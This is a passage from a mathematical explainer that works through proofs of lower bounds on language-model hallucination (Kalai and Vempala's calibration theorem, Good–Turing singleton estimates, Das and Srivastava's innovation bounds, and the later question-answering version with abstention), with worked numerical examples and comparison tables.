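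*g*(*H*) = *p*(*U*) − [*p*(*U*) − *q*(*U*)] − [*q*(*U*) − *g*(*U*)] − *g*(*F*∩*U*)

This is still an exact identity. It subtracts from the missing mass, *p*(*U*), the three things that can keep it from becoming fabrication: mass that averaging moves to seen facts, miscalibration, and guesses that are true. For the averaging model in the world of 101 factoids, this gives 0.5 − 0 − 0 − 0.01 = 0.49. The proof shows that all of these losses except miscalibration are almost always tiny.

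### Step 1: fix the data and leave the world open

In the theorem, the world *p* is drawn first and the training data second. Kalai and Vempala analyse the same events in the opposite order, starting with the training data and then drawing *p* from the posterior, the distribution over worlds given the data. Both orders give every combination of world and data the same probability, just as a guess at the top card of a deck is equally likely to be right whether the dealer shuffles before or after the guess.

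Fixing the data also fixes which factoids are seen and unseen, the model's probabilities and its groups, because the algorithm had no other information about the world. Only *p* is still random. In the world of 101 factoids, the two unseen facts could be any of 4,950 pairs, and the model's probabilities are the same for every pair. From here to step 5, every probability and expected value (written E) is an average over the worlds consistent with the data.

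### Step 2: a nearly calibrated model must give probability to unseen factoids

Miscalibration is the largest difference between the probabilities that *q* and *g* give to any one set of factoids. The unseen factoids are one such set, so

*g*(*U*) ≥ *q*(*U*) − Mis

This step needs no assumption about the world. The inequality can hold with equality, as it does for the model that gave 0.8 to the seen fact and 0.002 to each of the other factoids. For that model, *g*(*U*) is 0.2, *q*(*U*) is 0.5 and the miscalibration is 0.3.

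### Step 3: averaging moves little probability to seen facts

Averaging can take probability away from unseen facts. In the earlier group of nine seen facts and one unseen fact, it moves 0.252 of the unseen fact's 0.3 to the seen facts, which the model can state correctly. If this happened on a large scale, a calibrated model could fabricate much less than the missing mass.

To limit the loss, take a group *B* with *a* unseen factoids and *b* seen ones. Averaging spreads the group's probability equally, so the unseen members end up with the fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of *p*(*B*). They started with *p*(*U*∩*B*), which is no more than *p*(*B*). Their loss is therefore at most

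*p*(*U*∩*B*) × *b*/(*a* + *b*) ≤ *b* × *p*(*U*∩*B*)/*a*

For the group of ten, the left side is 0.27, slightly more than the actual loss of 0.252. The right side is *b* times the average true probability of the group's unseen members. Each seen fact can therefore take away at most as much probability as an average unseen factoid in its group has.

Now take the expected value over the possible worlds. The group is the same in all of them, so the expected average for its unseen members can't exceed the largest expected probability of any unseen factoid. Adding up the seen factoids in all the groups gives |*O*|, the total number seen. The result is Lemma 2 of Kalai and Vempala, applied to the unseen factoids:

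E[(*p*(*U*) − *q*(*U*))₊] ≤ |*O*| × max E[*p*(*y*)]

The maximum is over all unseen factoids *y*. The subscript plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. A difference can be negative because averaging sometimes raises the total probability of the unseen factoids. In the world of 101 factoids, grouping the seen fact (0.5) with the unseen fact of probability 0.3 gives each of them 0.4, which adds 0.1 to the unseen total. Such an increase allows more fabrication, so the proof can ignore it.

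The lemma would fail if the groups could depend on *p*. Someone who knew the true distribution could put each unseen fact in a group with many seen facts and no false factoids, and most of the missing mass would then move to the seen facts. A learner that doesn't know which unseen factoids are true could do this only by luck. The theorem therefore holds for any grouping based on the model's probabilities, but not for one based on the true probabilities.

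Regular probabilities make the right side of the lemma small. All unseen factoids then have the same expected probability. These probabilities sum to at most 1, so each is at most 1/|*U*|, and the expected loss is at most |*O*|/|*U*|. In the example, 100 million documents can state at most 10⁸ facts, and there are at least 10¹⁵ unseen factoids, so the expected loss is at most 10⁻⁷. Kalai and Vempala use the simpler limit |*F*|/|*H*|, which is at most *e*^(−*s*), or 10⁻⁶.

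### Step 4: almost none of the model's guesses are true

The model gives some probability to unseen factoids, and the part that lands on facts does not count as hallucination. Its expected size is

E[*g*(*F*∩*U*)] = Σ *g*(*y*) × P(*y* is true) ≤ max P(*y* is true)

with the sum and the maximum over unseen factoids. The inequality holds because the model's probabilities sum to at most 1, so the sum can't exceed the largest chance that any unseen factoid is true. The product inside the sum is legitimate because of step 1. With the data fixed, *g*(*y*) is a known number, so the model can't give more probability to a factoid in the worlds where it happens to be true.

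Under regular facts, every unseen factoid has the same chance of being true. This chance equals the expected number of unseen facts divided by the number of unseen factoids, and by sparsity it is at most *e*^(−*s*). In the example, a calibrated model that states something new in about 30% of its documents would state a new truth in about one document in three million.

This is the only step that links being unseen to being false. Without it, the argument would show only that a calibrated model must produce statements absent from its training data. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, call it the "pivotal step" and note that it leaves almost no probability for true discoveries. They argue that science is different because existing knowledge makes some untested ideas much more plausible than others. Their version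 adds a set of candidate statements, each with at least a fixed probability α of being true given the training data.

Uzunoglu and colleagues then follow the proof up to the point where it would subtract unseen truths, which gives a lower bound on *g*(*U*). Multiplying this bound by α and by the share of the model's unseen statements that are candidates gives a lower bound on expected discoveries, under the extra condition that no group mixes candidates with seen facts. If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model should produce one discovery for each false candidate. In their experiments on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, training sets with a higher singleton fraction led to more discoveries. Evidence about which unseen statements are true therefore reduces the falsehoods that a high singleton fraction implies, but as long as the candidates remain uncertain, a model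 that makes discoveries will also state falsehoods at a proportional rate.

### The theorem

Putting steps 2 to 4 into the identity gives

*p*(*U*) − Mis − *g*(*H*) ≤ [*p*(*U*) − *q*(*U*)] + *g*(*F*∩*U*)

The left side is the shortfall, the amount by which the hallucination rate falls below the missing mass minus miscalibration. Counting negative shortfalls as zero and taking expected values gives Theorem 1 of Kalai and Vempala:

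E[(*p*(*U*) − Mis − *g*(*H*))₊] ≤ max P(*y* is true) + |*O*| × max E[*p*(*y*)]

The theorem holds for any posterior and assumes neither sparsity nor regularity. Those assumptions only make the right side small. With perfect regularity, each of its two terms is at most *e*^(−*s*), so the expected shortfall is at most 2*e*^(−*s*), or two millionths in the example.

### Step 5: from an average to a guarantee

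The average shortfall can be small even if the shortfall is large in a few worlds, such as those where the model's guesses happen to be right. Markov's inequality limits how common these worlds can be, since a nonnegative quantity reaches *K* times its average with probability at most 1/*K*. The inequality applies only to nonnegative quantities, so the theorem counts negative shortfalls as zero.

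Kalai and Vempala assign two thirds of the permitted failure probability to this step. With *K* = 3/(2δ), the shortfall is below 2*e*^(−*s*) × 3/(2δ), or 3*e*^(−*s*)/δ, except with probability at most 2δ/3. Hence

*g*(*H*) ≥ *p*(*U*) − Mis − 3*e*^(−*s*)/δ

At 99% confidence, 3/δ is the factor of 300 that they quote in their introduction. (The introduction also mentions a "constant 60", which does not match the proof.)

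This completes the proof of a lower bound on hallucination, without using the Good–Turing estimate. The missing mass forces the model to fabricate. But we cannot compute the bound in this form, because *p*(*U*) depends on the unknown distribution of facts.

### Step 6: replace the missing mass with a count

The remaining third of the failure probability goes to the estimate. The one-sided guarantee derived earlier, with δ/3 in place of δ, is

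*p*(*U*) ≥ singleton fraction − √(6 ln(6/δ)/*n*)

Substituting this into the bound from step 5 gives Corollary 1. The probability in step 5 is over random worlds, for any fixed training data, while the probability in the Good–Turing guarantee is over random training data, for any fixed world. Both guarantees still hold when the world and the training data are both random, so the probability that either fails is at most 2δ/3 + δ/3 = δ.

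Using the singleton fraction adds an error term and also weakens the guarantee. Das and Srivastava restate the corollary with *p*(*U*), and in that form it holds for any training data, whereas the version with the singleton fraction holds only for nearly all training sets. Suppose a world had 100 million equally common facts, and 100 million draws produced each of them once. The singleton fraction would be 1 and the missing mass zero, so the corollary would predict constant fabrication by a calibrated model that had seen every fact. The guarantee allows for such exceptions because they are so improbable. The probability of this one is about one in 10^(43,000,000).

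Altering the collection can change the singleton count without changing the missing mass. If someone added a second copy of every document, no singletons would remain and the estimate would drop to zero. The same facts would still be missing, so a calibrated model would have to fabricate as much as before, but the bound would be useless. If someone instead deleted all repeats, every remaining fact would be a singleton and the estimate would rise to 1. The bound would then be false, because the missing mass would still be about 0.3. In both cases steps 1 to 5 still hold, but step 6 fails because the documents are no longer independent draws.

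### Confidence and miscalibration

Raising the required confidence affects the two allowances very differently. The table keeps the same world and training collection and assumes a perfectly calibrated model.

| Confidence | Allowance for sparsity | Allowance for the estimate | Lower bound on hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.00003 | 0.0005 | 0.2995 |
| 99% | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.299 |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 0.0008 | 0.269 |
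| 99.9999% | 3 | 0.001 | none |

The sparsity allowance grows in proportion to 1/δ because Markov's inequality uses only the average shortfall, not how shortfalls vary around it. The allowance for the estimate grows only with the square root of a logarithm because it relies on the concentration results.

The allowance for the estimate shrinks like 1/√*n*, so it is negligible for realistic data sizes, as Miao and Kearns write. They say the same of the sparsity allowance, but it does not depend on the amount of data. It is negligible only if false factoids greatly outnumber true ones, as they do for detailed reports of lunches but not for birthdays.

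When both allowances are small, the important subtraction is miscalibration. One can also rearrange the corollary into a lower bound on miscalibration:

Mis ≥ singleton fraction − *g*(*H*) − allowances

If a model trained on the example collection fabricated in only 5% of its documents, its miscalibration would have to be at least 0.249. The theorem therefore allows a model to have a low hallucination rate, but sets a minimum for how miscalibrated such a model must be.

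Miao and Kearns found a similar pattern in bigram models, which predict each entry in a film record from only the entry before it. As the singleton fraction of the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%, and miscalibration also rose. When every training record was a singleton, about half of the output was still correct. Training records would make up hardly any of a new sample, so a calibrated model would have repeated them much less often.

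### Without regular probabilities

Corollary 2 drops the assumption of regular probabilities and keeps regular facts. Steps 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 are unchanged, but step 3 now needs another limit on the expected probability of an unseen factoid. Kalai and Vempala use the fact that *p*(*y*) is zero when *y* is false and at most 1 when it is true, so E[*p*(*y*)] is at most the chance that *y* is true. That chance is at most *e*^(−*s*), and the number of seen factoids is at most about *n*, so the expected loss from averaging is at most about *ne*^(−*s*). After Markov's inequality, the sparsity allowance becomes

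3*ne*^(−*s*)/δ

In the example this is 3 × 10⁸ × 10⁻⁶/0.01, or 30,000. The corollary then gives a lower bound of about −30,000 on the hallucination rate, which any model satisfies. A positive bound would require more than 10²⁰ false factoids instead of 10¹⁵.

More data weakens the bound further. Das and Srivastava calculate that it becomes vacuous at every confidence level once the number of documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen factoids per fact, which is a million here. They use a different argument to rule out the possible inference that a large enough collection could eliminate hallucination.

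The factor *n* is largely an artifact of the proof, which allows an unseen fact to have a probability as high as 1. After 100 million documents, any fact that common would almost certainly have appeared. A fact with probability above 3 × 10⁻⁷ is missing with probability below *e*^(−30), and there can be at most about 3.3 million such facts, so the chance that any of them is missing is less than one in a million.

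If we set those rare cases aside, we can replace the limit of 1 with 3 × 10⁻⁷. The expected loss from averaging is then at most 10⁸ × 3 × 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁶, or 0.00003, compared with 100 in Corollary 2. Applying Markov's inequality as before gives *g*(*H*) ≥ 0.295 − Mis at almost exactly 99% confidence. So for large collections, the bound depends mainly on the assumption of regular facts. It would still not apply to an algorithm that could identify which unseen factoids were true.

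Corollary 3 relaxes both regularity conditions by the factor *r* defined earlier, instead of dropping one of them. The sparsity allowance becomes 3*re*^(−*s*)/δ. In the example, the bound for a calibrated model stays positive until *r* reaches about 1,000. Setting *r* to 1 gives Corollary 1.

### Several kinds of facts

A model writes about many kinds of facts, and a single rate for all of them can hide large differences. Corollary 4 gives a separate bound for each of *k* kinds, and all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. For kind *i*,

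*g*(*H*ᵢ) ≥ singleton fractionᵢ − Misᵢ − 3*ke*^(−*s*)/δ − √(6 ln(6*k*/δ)/*n*)

To prove it, Kalai and Vempala apply Corollary 1 to each kind with a failure probability of δ/*k*. The chance that at least one of the *k* bounds fails is then at most δ. With ten kinds in a collection of 100 million documents, and a million falsehoods per fact in each kind, the allowances total 0.0037 instead of 0.0009.

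That is still small compared with a singleton fraction of 0.3, but the singleton fraction of each kind is a share of all the documents. If only 1% of the documents contain citations, and 30% of those contain a citation found nowhere else, the singleton fraction for citations is 0.003. This is less than the allowances, so the corollary gives no lower bound for citations, even though the model may invent nearly a third of the citations it writes.

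One can avoid this by treating the million documents with citations as a separate sample. They are independent draws from the distribution of such documents, so the same proof applies if the regularity assumptions hold for them. The singleton fraction is then 0.3, and the allowances total about 0.010. The fraction of the model's citations that are fabricated would therefore be at least 0.29 minus its miscalibration on citations.

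## How far the bound can be improved

In the example with a billion facts and 100 million documents, a perfectly calibrated model must fabricate in at least 29.9% of the documents it writes. Kalai and Vempala construct a model that hallucinates no more than the bound requires, so no theorem can raise this minimum. A better theorem might still reach the same minimum from weaker assumptions. Das and Srivastava don't assume regular probabilities, but their result becomes extremely weak once they express it in terms of missing facts.

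### A model that meets the bound

The construction takes the singleton fraction of the training collection, 0.3 in the example, and divides that probability equally among the unseen factoids. It divides the remaining 0.7 equally among the seen ones. To produce text, the model picks a factoid with these probabilities and outputs the alphabetically first document that states it.

Every false factoid is unseen, and the unseen factoids have a total probability of 0.3, so the model hallucinates at most 30% of the time. Its hallucination rate is very close to 30%, because at most about one unseen factoid in a million is true.

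The model is also nearly calibrated. It uses only two probabilities, so there are two groups, the seen factoids and the unseen ones. The unseen group has probability *p*(*U*) in the world and 0.3 in the model. The seen group is off by the same amount in the other direction, so

Mis = |*p*(*U*) − singleton fraction|

For 100 million documents, the error of the Good–Turing estimate is at most about 0.0007 at 99% confidence. By Corollary 1, this model must then hallucinate at least 29.8% of the time, and its actual rate is 30%.

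It is useless as a language model. A fact stated in a million of the training documents has a true probability of about 1%, but the model gives it a probability of less than one in 40 million, the same as it gives a fact stated once. It also gives zero probability to every wording of a fact except one, so its log-loss on real text is infinite. Running it would require tracking 10¹⁵ unseen factoids.

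None of this matters for the argument, because the theorem covers every learning algorithm, however bad. A bound that used 1.1 times the singleton fraction in place of the singleton fraction would require this model to hallucinate at least 32.8% of the time, but it hallucinates less often than that. Extra assumptions about the facts, such as sparsity or regularity, wouldn't make this bound valid, because the construction works in any world.

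A stronger bound could still hold for a narrower class of models, such as those that predict text well, but restricting the class seems unlikely to improve the bound much. A less crude model could vary its wording and use a smoothed version of Good's general formula to set separate total probabilities for facts seen once, twice and so on. It would predict far better and still give the unseen factoids a total probability of 0.3. For the later version of the theorem, which includes questions, Kalai and colleagues describe a matching model that is exactly calibrated and that an efficient algorithm can produce.

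The same construction shows that the theorem's bound must subtract miscalibration in full. If the model gives the unseen factoids a total of 0.1 instead of 0.3, its hallucination rate falls to about 0.1 and its miscalibration rises to about 0.2. The hallucination rate can therefore fall by as much as miscalibration rises, as Corollary 1 allows.

### From innovation to hallucination

Das and Srivastava argue that hallucination is unavoidable for a calibrated model because of innovation, the tendency to make statements absent from the training data. The innovation rate is *g*(*U*), the probability that the model's next statement is unseen. Unlike the missing mass, which depends on the world and the training data, the innovation rate depends on the model and the training data, so a developer who has the data can estimate it directly by generating statements and counting the new ones. Das and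 Srivastava also ask whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration.

They keep the assumption of regular facts but express sparsity as a limit, *K*, on the number of facts in any possible world. In the example, *K* is 10⁹ and |*U*|, the number of unseen factoids, is about 10¹⁵, so *K*/|*U*| is about one in a million.

The hallucination rate *g*(*H*) is easy to bound from above. The training data contain only facts, so every hallucination is unseen, and *g*(*H*) can't exceed *g*(*U*), the probability that the model generates an unseen statement. A model that only repeats statements from its training data therefore never hallucinates.

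The other direction uses the limit from step 4 of the original proof. Every unseen factoid has the same chance *q* of being true, and by sparsity *q* is at most *K*/|*U*|. A model that innovates at all gives positive probability to some unseen factoid. With probability at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|, or 99.9999% in the example, that factoid is false and the model therefore has some hallucination.

Real language models usually give every string some probability, so for them only the rate is informative. The same *q* gives a bound on it. The expected probability that the model gives to unseen truths is *q* × *g*(*U*), which is at most *g*(*U*) × *K*/|*U*|. By Markov's inequality, the actual amount is less than 1/δ times this limit, except with probability at most δ. Subtracting it from *g*(*U*) leaves

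*g*(*H*) ≥ *g*(*U*) × (1 − *K*/(δ|*U*|))

with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ between *K*/|*U*| and 1. At 99% confidence, the factor in brackets is 0.9999. A model that says something new in 30% of its documents says something false in at least 29.997% of them.

If some unseen factoids are up to *r* times as likely to be true as the average one, *K* becomes *rK* in this formula. When *r* is 20, as in the world where people mildly prefer popular lunches, the factor is still 0.998.

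The innovation bound contains neither the number of training documents nor miscalibration. Leaving out miscalibration is an advantage, because a model can be badly calibrated in ways unrelated to hallucination. Suppose the missing mass and the innovation rate are both 0.3, but the model states one group of seen facts 20% of the time when people state them 60% of the time, and states other seen facts more often by the same amount. Its miscalibration is 0.4, so Kalai and Vempala's bound is negative. The innovation bound is still 0.29997, since shifting probability among seen facts doesn't make any new statement true.

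### Scattering and spiking

The rate bound falls to zero when δ reaches *K*/|*U*|. No positive bound could hold with much higher confidence, because a model can put all its new probability on a single unseen factoid. If *q* is one in a million, that factoid is true one time in a million, and in that case the model doesn't hallucinate at all.

Das and Srivastava have a second bound that remains positive at exactly this level of confidence. With probability at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|,

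*g*(*H*) ≥ *g*(*U*)/(*K* + 1)

The proof considers the unseen factoid to which the model gives the most probability. If that probability is at most *g*(*U*)/(*K* + 1), then the unseen facts, of which there are at most *K*, have a total probability of at most *Kg*(*U*)/(*K* + 1). Falsehoods therefore get at least *g*(*U*)/(*K* + 1), whichever unseen factoids are true. If the factoid's probability is higher than *g*(*U*)/(*K* + 1), it alone puts the hallucination rate above that bound unless it happens to be true, which has a chance of at most *K*/|*U*|.

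This explains why neither strategy helps, but it adds almost nothing numerically. With an innovation rate of 0.3, it guarantees a hallucination rate of at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ at a failure probability of one in a million. At a failure probability of two in a million, the first bound already guarantees at least 0.15. The first bound is at least as strong once δ reaches (*K* + 1)/|*U*|, which in this example is one part in a billion above the value at which the first bound falls to zero.

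### Back to missing mass

The innovation bounds are based on the model's behavior. To derive from them a theorem like Kalai and Vempala's, which predicts hallucination from missing facts, one also has to show how much a calibrated model innovates.

A calibrated model can innovate without sparsity or regularity. It gives each factoid the average probability of its group. If a fact is missing from the training data, its group has a positive total probability, so the missing fact gets a positive probability too.

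The amount follows from step 3 of the original proof, where the unseen members of a group with *a* unseen and *b* seen factoids end up with *a*/(*a* + *b*) of its probability. This is at least 1/(1 + *b*) if there are any unseen members. All seen factoids are facts, so *b* is at most *K*. Averaging therefore preserves at least 1/(*K* + 1) of the missing mass in every group, and allowing for miscalibration gives

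*g*(*U*) ≥ *p*(*U*)/(*K* + 1) − Mis

Unlike Kalai and Vempala's limit on the loss from averaging, this one holds even if someone chose the groups with full knowledge of the world, and it needs no regularity. Combining it with the first innovation bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

*g*(*H*) ≥ *p*(*U*)/(*K* + 1) − Mis − 1/(δ|*U*|)

With *K* at 10⁹ and a missing mass of 0.3, the first term is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. At 99% confidence the last term is only 10⁻¹³, so a perfectly calibrated model must fabricate in at least about one document in 3.3 billion. The bound is negative, and therefore uninformative, if miscalibration exceeds 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The matching model above is miscalibrated only by the error of the Good–Turing estimate, but that error is typically more than 100,000 times this limit.

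The table compares the bounds in the example, using the true missing mass instead of its estimate. The first three rows assume a perfectly calibrated model and a missing mass of 0.3. The last row applies to any model with an innovation rate of 0.3.

| Bound | Assumptions besides sparsity | Minimum hallucination rate at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala, Corollary 1 | regular facts and regular probabilities | 0.2998 |
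| Kalai and Vempala, Corollary 2 | regular facts | none |
| Das and Srivastava, from missing mass | regular facts | 0.0000000003 |
| Das and Srivastava, from innovation | regular facts | 0.29997 |

Das and Srivastava say the third row qualitatively recovers the first under weaker assumptions, and acknowledge that its bound is looser by a factor of *K* + 1. The bound is positive where Corollary 2 is vacuous, and it doesn't get worse as the collection grows. It establishes that hallucination occurs, but only at a rate of at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would be too small to concern anyone who uses a language model.

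The factor of *K* + 1 covers a case that practically never arises, in which a single unseen fact holds most of the missing mass and shares a group with nearly all the seen facts. Excluding such common unseen facts gave the earlier minimum of 0.295, which also doesn't assume regular probabilities. That minimum holds for nearly all training collections, while Das and Srivastava's holds given any particular collection. For most purposes, a bound a billion times as large is worth the weaker guarantee.

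Corollary 2 is also less sensitive to the number of documents than it looks. Its allowance for averaging is proportional to the number of distinct facts in them, but Kalai and Vempala replace this with the number of documents. The number of distinct facts can't exceed *K* either, so the allowance stops growing once the documents contain every fact. If the example had 10²² false factoids instead of 10¹⁵, the whole allowance for sparsity at 99% confidence would never exceed about 0.01, however many documents there were.

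Das and Srivastava conclude that more training data alone cannot eliminate hallucination once a model innovates. This is true as long as the innovation rate stays fixed, but for a calibrated model, more data reduce the missing mass and therefore the amount of innovation that calibration requires.

### Whether the innovation bound is a restatement

Sparsity and regular facts together imply that any given unseen statement is almost certainly false. It then follows from the innovation bound that the unseen statements a model makes are almost always false. One could fairly object that this only restates the assumption with a short calculation added.

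Uzunoglu and colleagues' version of the theorem partly supports the objection. It assumes that each candidate statement has a chance between α and β of being true. Among the candidates that a model states, the expected ratio of truths to falsehoods then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β), so the hallucination rate depends on these chances as well as on the innovation rate. If the chances range from 20% to 50%, between 50% and 80% of the model's new candidate statements are false, instead of 99.9999%.

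In the chemistry experiments that tested a model on held-out materials from the database used for training, a higher singleton fraction led to more new formulas, both correct and incorrect. A developer who counted the new formulas would have learned how much the model was guessing, but not how often it was wrong.

Das and Srivastava's defence is that they set out to find the weakest condition that implies hallucination within Kalai and Vempala's framework, and so to isolate what calibration contributes. The innovation results show that calibration contributes only by making the model give probability to unseen statements. A model that does this hallucinates whether or not it is calibrated. The original theorem puts calibration and hallucination in one inequality, so a reader could suppose that calibration itself causes hallucination.

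Further training that damages a model's calibration won't reduce hallucination unless the model makes fewer unseen statements or the training adds information about which of them are true. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could provide this information. They also suggest treating documents that a model can look up as part of its observed data. A model with a search tool would then still hallucinate to the extent that it makes statements found neither in its training data nor in the documents it can search.

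The objection seems correct about the innovation bound, but it applies equally to the original bound. Both rely on the calculation in step 4, so both get the falsity of unseen statements from their assumptions. The assumptions don't already include the claim that a calibrated model must innovate at nearly the rate of the missing mass. Das and Srivastava's general argument is too weak by a factor of a billion to prove that claim, so steps 2 and 3 of the original proof are still needed.

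Other impossibility results don't involve calibration. In *No Free Lunch* (2024), Wu, Grama and Szpankowski construct two models such that any rule for choosing between them will, in some world, pick the model that is always wrong over the one that is always right, and will do so more than a third of the time, even if all the training data is true. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) studies a trade-off between producing only valid outputs and covering all of them, and *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that some collections of languages can be generated only if the algorithm is allowed to err at a certain rate.

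## The bound with questions and "I don't know"

Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies to a model that writes without a prompt and so picks its own subjects. Most people instead ask language models questions, which the model can't choose but can answer with "I don't know". In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to this case. The new bound is also much tighter for birthdays, because the allowance for sparsity at 99% confidence drops from 82 percentage points to about half a point.

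The result is Theorem 2 in the September 2025 preprint and Theorem 3 in the version that Kalai and colleagues published in Nature in April 2026. Both versions have the same constants. The theorem number changed because the special case without prompts is a separate theorem in the Nature version.

### Questions with one right answer

Questions come from a fixed distribution, in which some can be far more common than others. Each question has a set of possible answers, such as the 365 dates for a birthday, and exactly one is correct. The correct answer is drawn uniformly at random from the set, independently of the answers to other questions. When a question comes up, people answer it with a probability fixed for that question, and otherwise write "I don't know", which always counts as valid. A birthday question therefore has 364 wrong responses and two valid ones.

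The training data are *N* independent examples, each consisting of a question and a valid response. The hallucination rate, err, is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to a new question from the same distribution. Kalai and colleagues admit that real training text isn't a set of ideal dialogues on the questions users will later ask. They expect even higher error rates when the training data fall short of this ideal, but they don't prove it.

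These assumptions replace sparsity and regularity. The learner can know how common every question is and how often people answer it, as long as it has to get the answers from the training data. Real birthdays nearly satisfy these assumptions, but they are not spread quite evenly over the year, and twins' birthdays are not independent, since one nearly always reveals the other.

### Counting answers

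The items counted are now questions, and a question counts as seen only if at least one training example contains an answer to it. A singleton is a question with an answer in exactly one training example. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by *N*, which includes the examples where the response is "I don't know".

Suppose the ten draws A, B, A, C, F, B, D, A, F, E are questions about six people's birthdays, and the response is "I don't know" for E and for one of the two Fs. C and D are singletons, and so is F, because only one of its two draws has an answer. E appears in the data but has no answer, so it is not a singleton. The singleton rate is 3/10.

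The missing mass likewise becomes the probability that the next example answers a question that no training example has answered. An "I don't know" response adds nothing to this probability because it contains no new fact.

The classical guarantee for the Good–Turing estimate doesn't cover abstentions, but Kalai and colleagues make it apply by treating them all as one item, whatever the question. The ten draws become A, B, A, C, F, B, D, A, \*, \*, which is an ordinary sample from a distribution. Two small discrepancies remain. If the data contain exactly one abstention, it looks like an extra singleton and adds 1/*N* to the estimate. If they contain none, the missing mass includes the probability of abstaining, but an item that never came up in *N* draws almost certainly has a probability of at most a few times 1/*N*. After allowing for both, the singleton rate is within about 11/√*N* of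 the adjusted missing mass with 99% probability, which is 0.0011 for 100 million examples.

### From judging answers to giving them

The proof then relates answering questions to an easier task, which is judging whether a given response is valid. In this test, half of the responses come from the true distribution and are valid, and the other half are wrong answers picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. For birthdays, it accepts a response if it would give that response with a probability above 1/364, and rejects it otherwise. Let err_iiv be the judge's error rate, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The lemma, Theorem 2 in the Nature version, holds for any language model:

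err ≥ 2 err_iiv − (largest number of valid responses)/(smallest number of wrong ones) − δ

The middle term is 2/364 for birthdays. In earlier sections δ stood for a failure probability, but here it stands for miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses it accepts and their total probability in the true distribution.

The factor of 2 arises because half of the test's cases are valid responses and half are wrong answers. If the judge accepts a wrong date, the model generates that date with probability above 1/364, while the test presents it with probability half of 1/364. If the judge rejects valid responses, the test counts them at half their true probability. The model gives the rejected responses as much total probability as the true distribution does, to within δ. At most two of them are valid for any question, and the model gives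 each of those at most 1/364, so nearly all of that probability falls on wrong answers.

The lemma covers more than missing facts. Kalai and colleagues apply a version of it to a trigram model completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". The model uses only the last two words, which are the same in both sentences, so it can't distinguish when "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. It must be wrong at least half the time on average, however much text it is trained on.

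### Answers drawn after training

For arbitrary facts, it remains to show that the judge does badly on questions that are never answered in the training data. The data contain no information about these answers, so every probability stays the same if we imagine that the answers are drawn at random only after training, when the model and its judgments are already fixed. Kalai and colleagues call this the "key trick", and the proof for unprompted models began with the same reordering.

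Suppose a judge accepts 100 of the 365 possible dates for an unanswered birthday question. The correct date, picked afterwards, has a 265/365 (73%) chance of being one the judge rejected. On average, the judge also accepts 27% of the wrong dates. Accepting more dates lowers the first error rate and raises the second by the same amount, so the two always add up to 100%.

On an unanswered question, the judge can do no better than guess at random. Kalai and colleagues compare the task to labelling photographs of pets with their birthdays, which no algorithm could learn to do. Each unanswered question adds, on average, at least half of its share of the missing mass to err_iiv, so 2 err_iiv is on average at least the missing mass.

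A particular model could still be lucky. Because the answers are independent, luck mostly averages out unless a few questions account for much of the missing mass, and questions that common would almost certainly have appeared in the training data with an answer. With 100 million training examples, it is very unlikely that any question left unanswered in the data has a probability above 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. If none does, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that luck reduces 2 err_iiv by more than 0.0018 is at most 1 in 600.

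The new theorem improves the bound for birthdays so much because it replaces Markov's inequality, which multiplied the ratio of true to false statements by 300 in the earlier proof, with a sharper inequality. The sharper inequality relies on people's birthdays being independent. If all the people missing from the data shared one unknown birthday, a model that guessed the same date for everyone would have a 1 in 365 chance of making no mistakes.

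### The bound for birthdays

Putting the pieces together gives the theorem. For any learning algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |*E*_c| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*. There is also an efficient algorithm that produces a model with δ = 0 and, with probability at least 99%,

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|*E*_c| + 1) + 13/√*N*

This matching model memorizes every answer in the training data. When the data doesn't contain the answer to a question, the model outputs "I don't know" as often as people do for that question and otherwise picks an answer at random. When it guesses a birthday, it picks the wrong date 364 times out of 365.

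The table applies both formulas to birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.2.

| Training examples | Sampling term, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* | Lower bound if δ = 0 | Upper bound for the matching model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | none | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.201 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 | 0.200 |

With 100 million examples, the bound subtracts 0.0055 for the two valid responses and 0.0146 for sampling, so err ≥ 0.18 − δ. With one million examples, the sampling term alone is 0.118, more than half of the singleton rate. Below about 330,000 examples, the lower bound is negative.

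Much of the sampling term comes from simplifying the formula and isn't needed for the proof. For a million examples, the terms from the separate steps of the proof add up to only 0.027, and using that total would raise the lower bound from 0.077 to about 0.167. The statement that a singleton rate of 20% implies hallucination on at least 20% of birthday facts leaves out all of these terms, which makes little difference for large collections.

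Kalai and colleagues give examples of facts with high and low singleton rates. Obituaries often appear only once, and so do many details in the notes of town meetings. The singleton rate for the capitals of countries is zero, so the theorem gives no bound for them. A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. Books and articles tend to be mentioned in many places, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because models store titles less reliably than a database would.

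Training a model on many examples of people admitting ignorance isn't enough to teach it to admit its own. For example, suppose that a collection of 100 million answers has a singleton rate of 0.2, and someone adds 100 million examples of "I don't know", spread over the questions in proportion to how common they are. The number of singletons stays the same while *N* doubles, so the singleton rate falls to 0.1. A matching model for the new collection says "I don't know" half the time, even to questions whose answers it has memorized. It is wrong about 10% of the time, which is still 20% of the answers it gives. The abstentions in its training data reflect what the writers didn't know, which is unrelated to what is missing from the data.

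### What δ measures

To see what δ does, suppose the missing mass is 0.2 and the training data always give an answer. Here are four models that training could produce.

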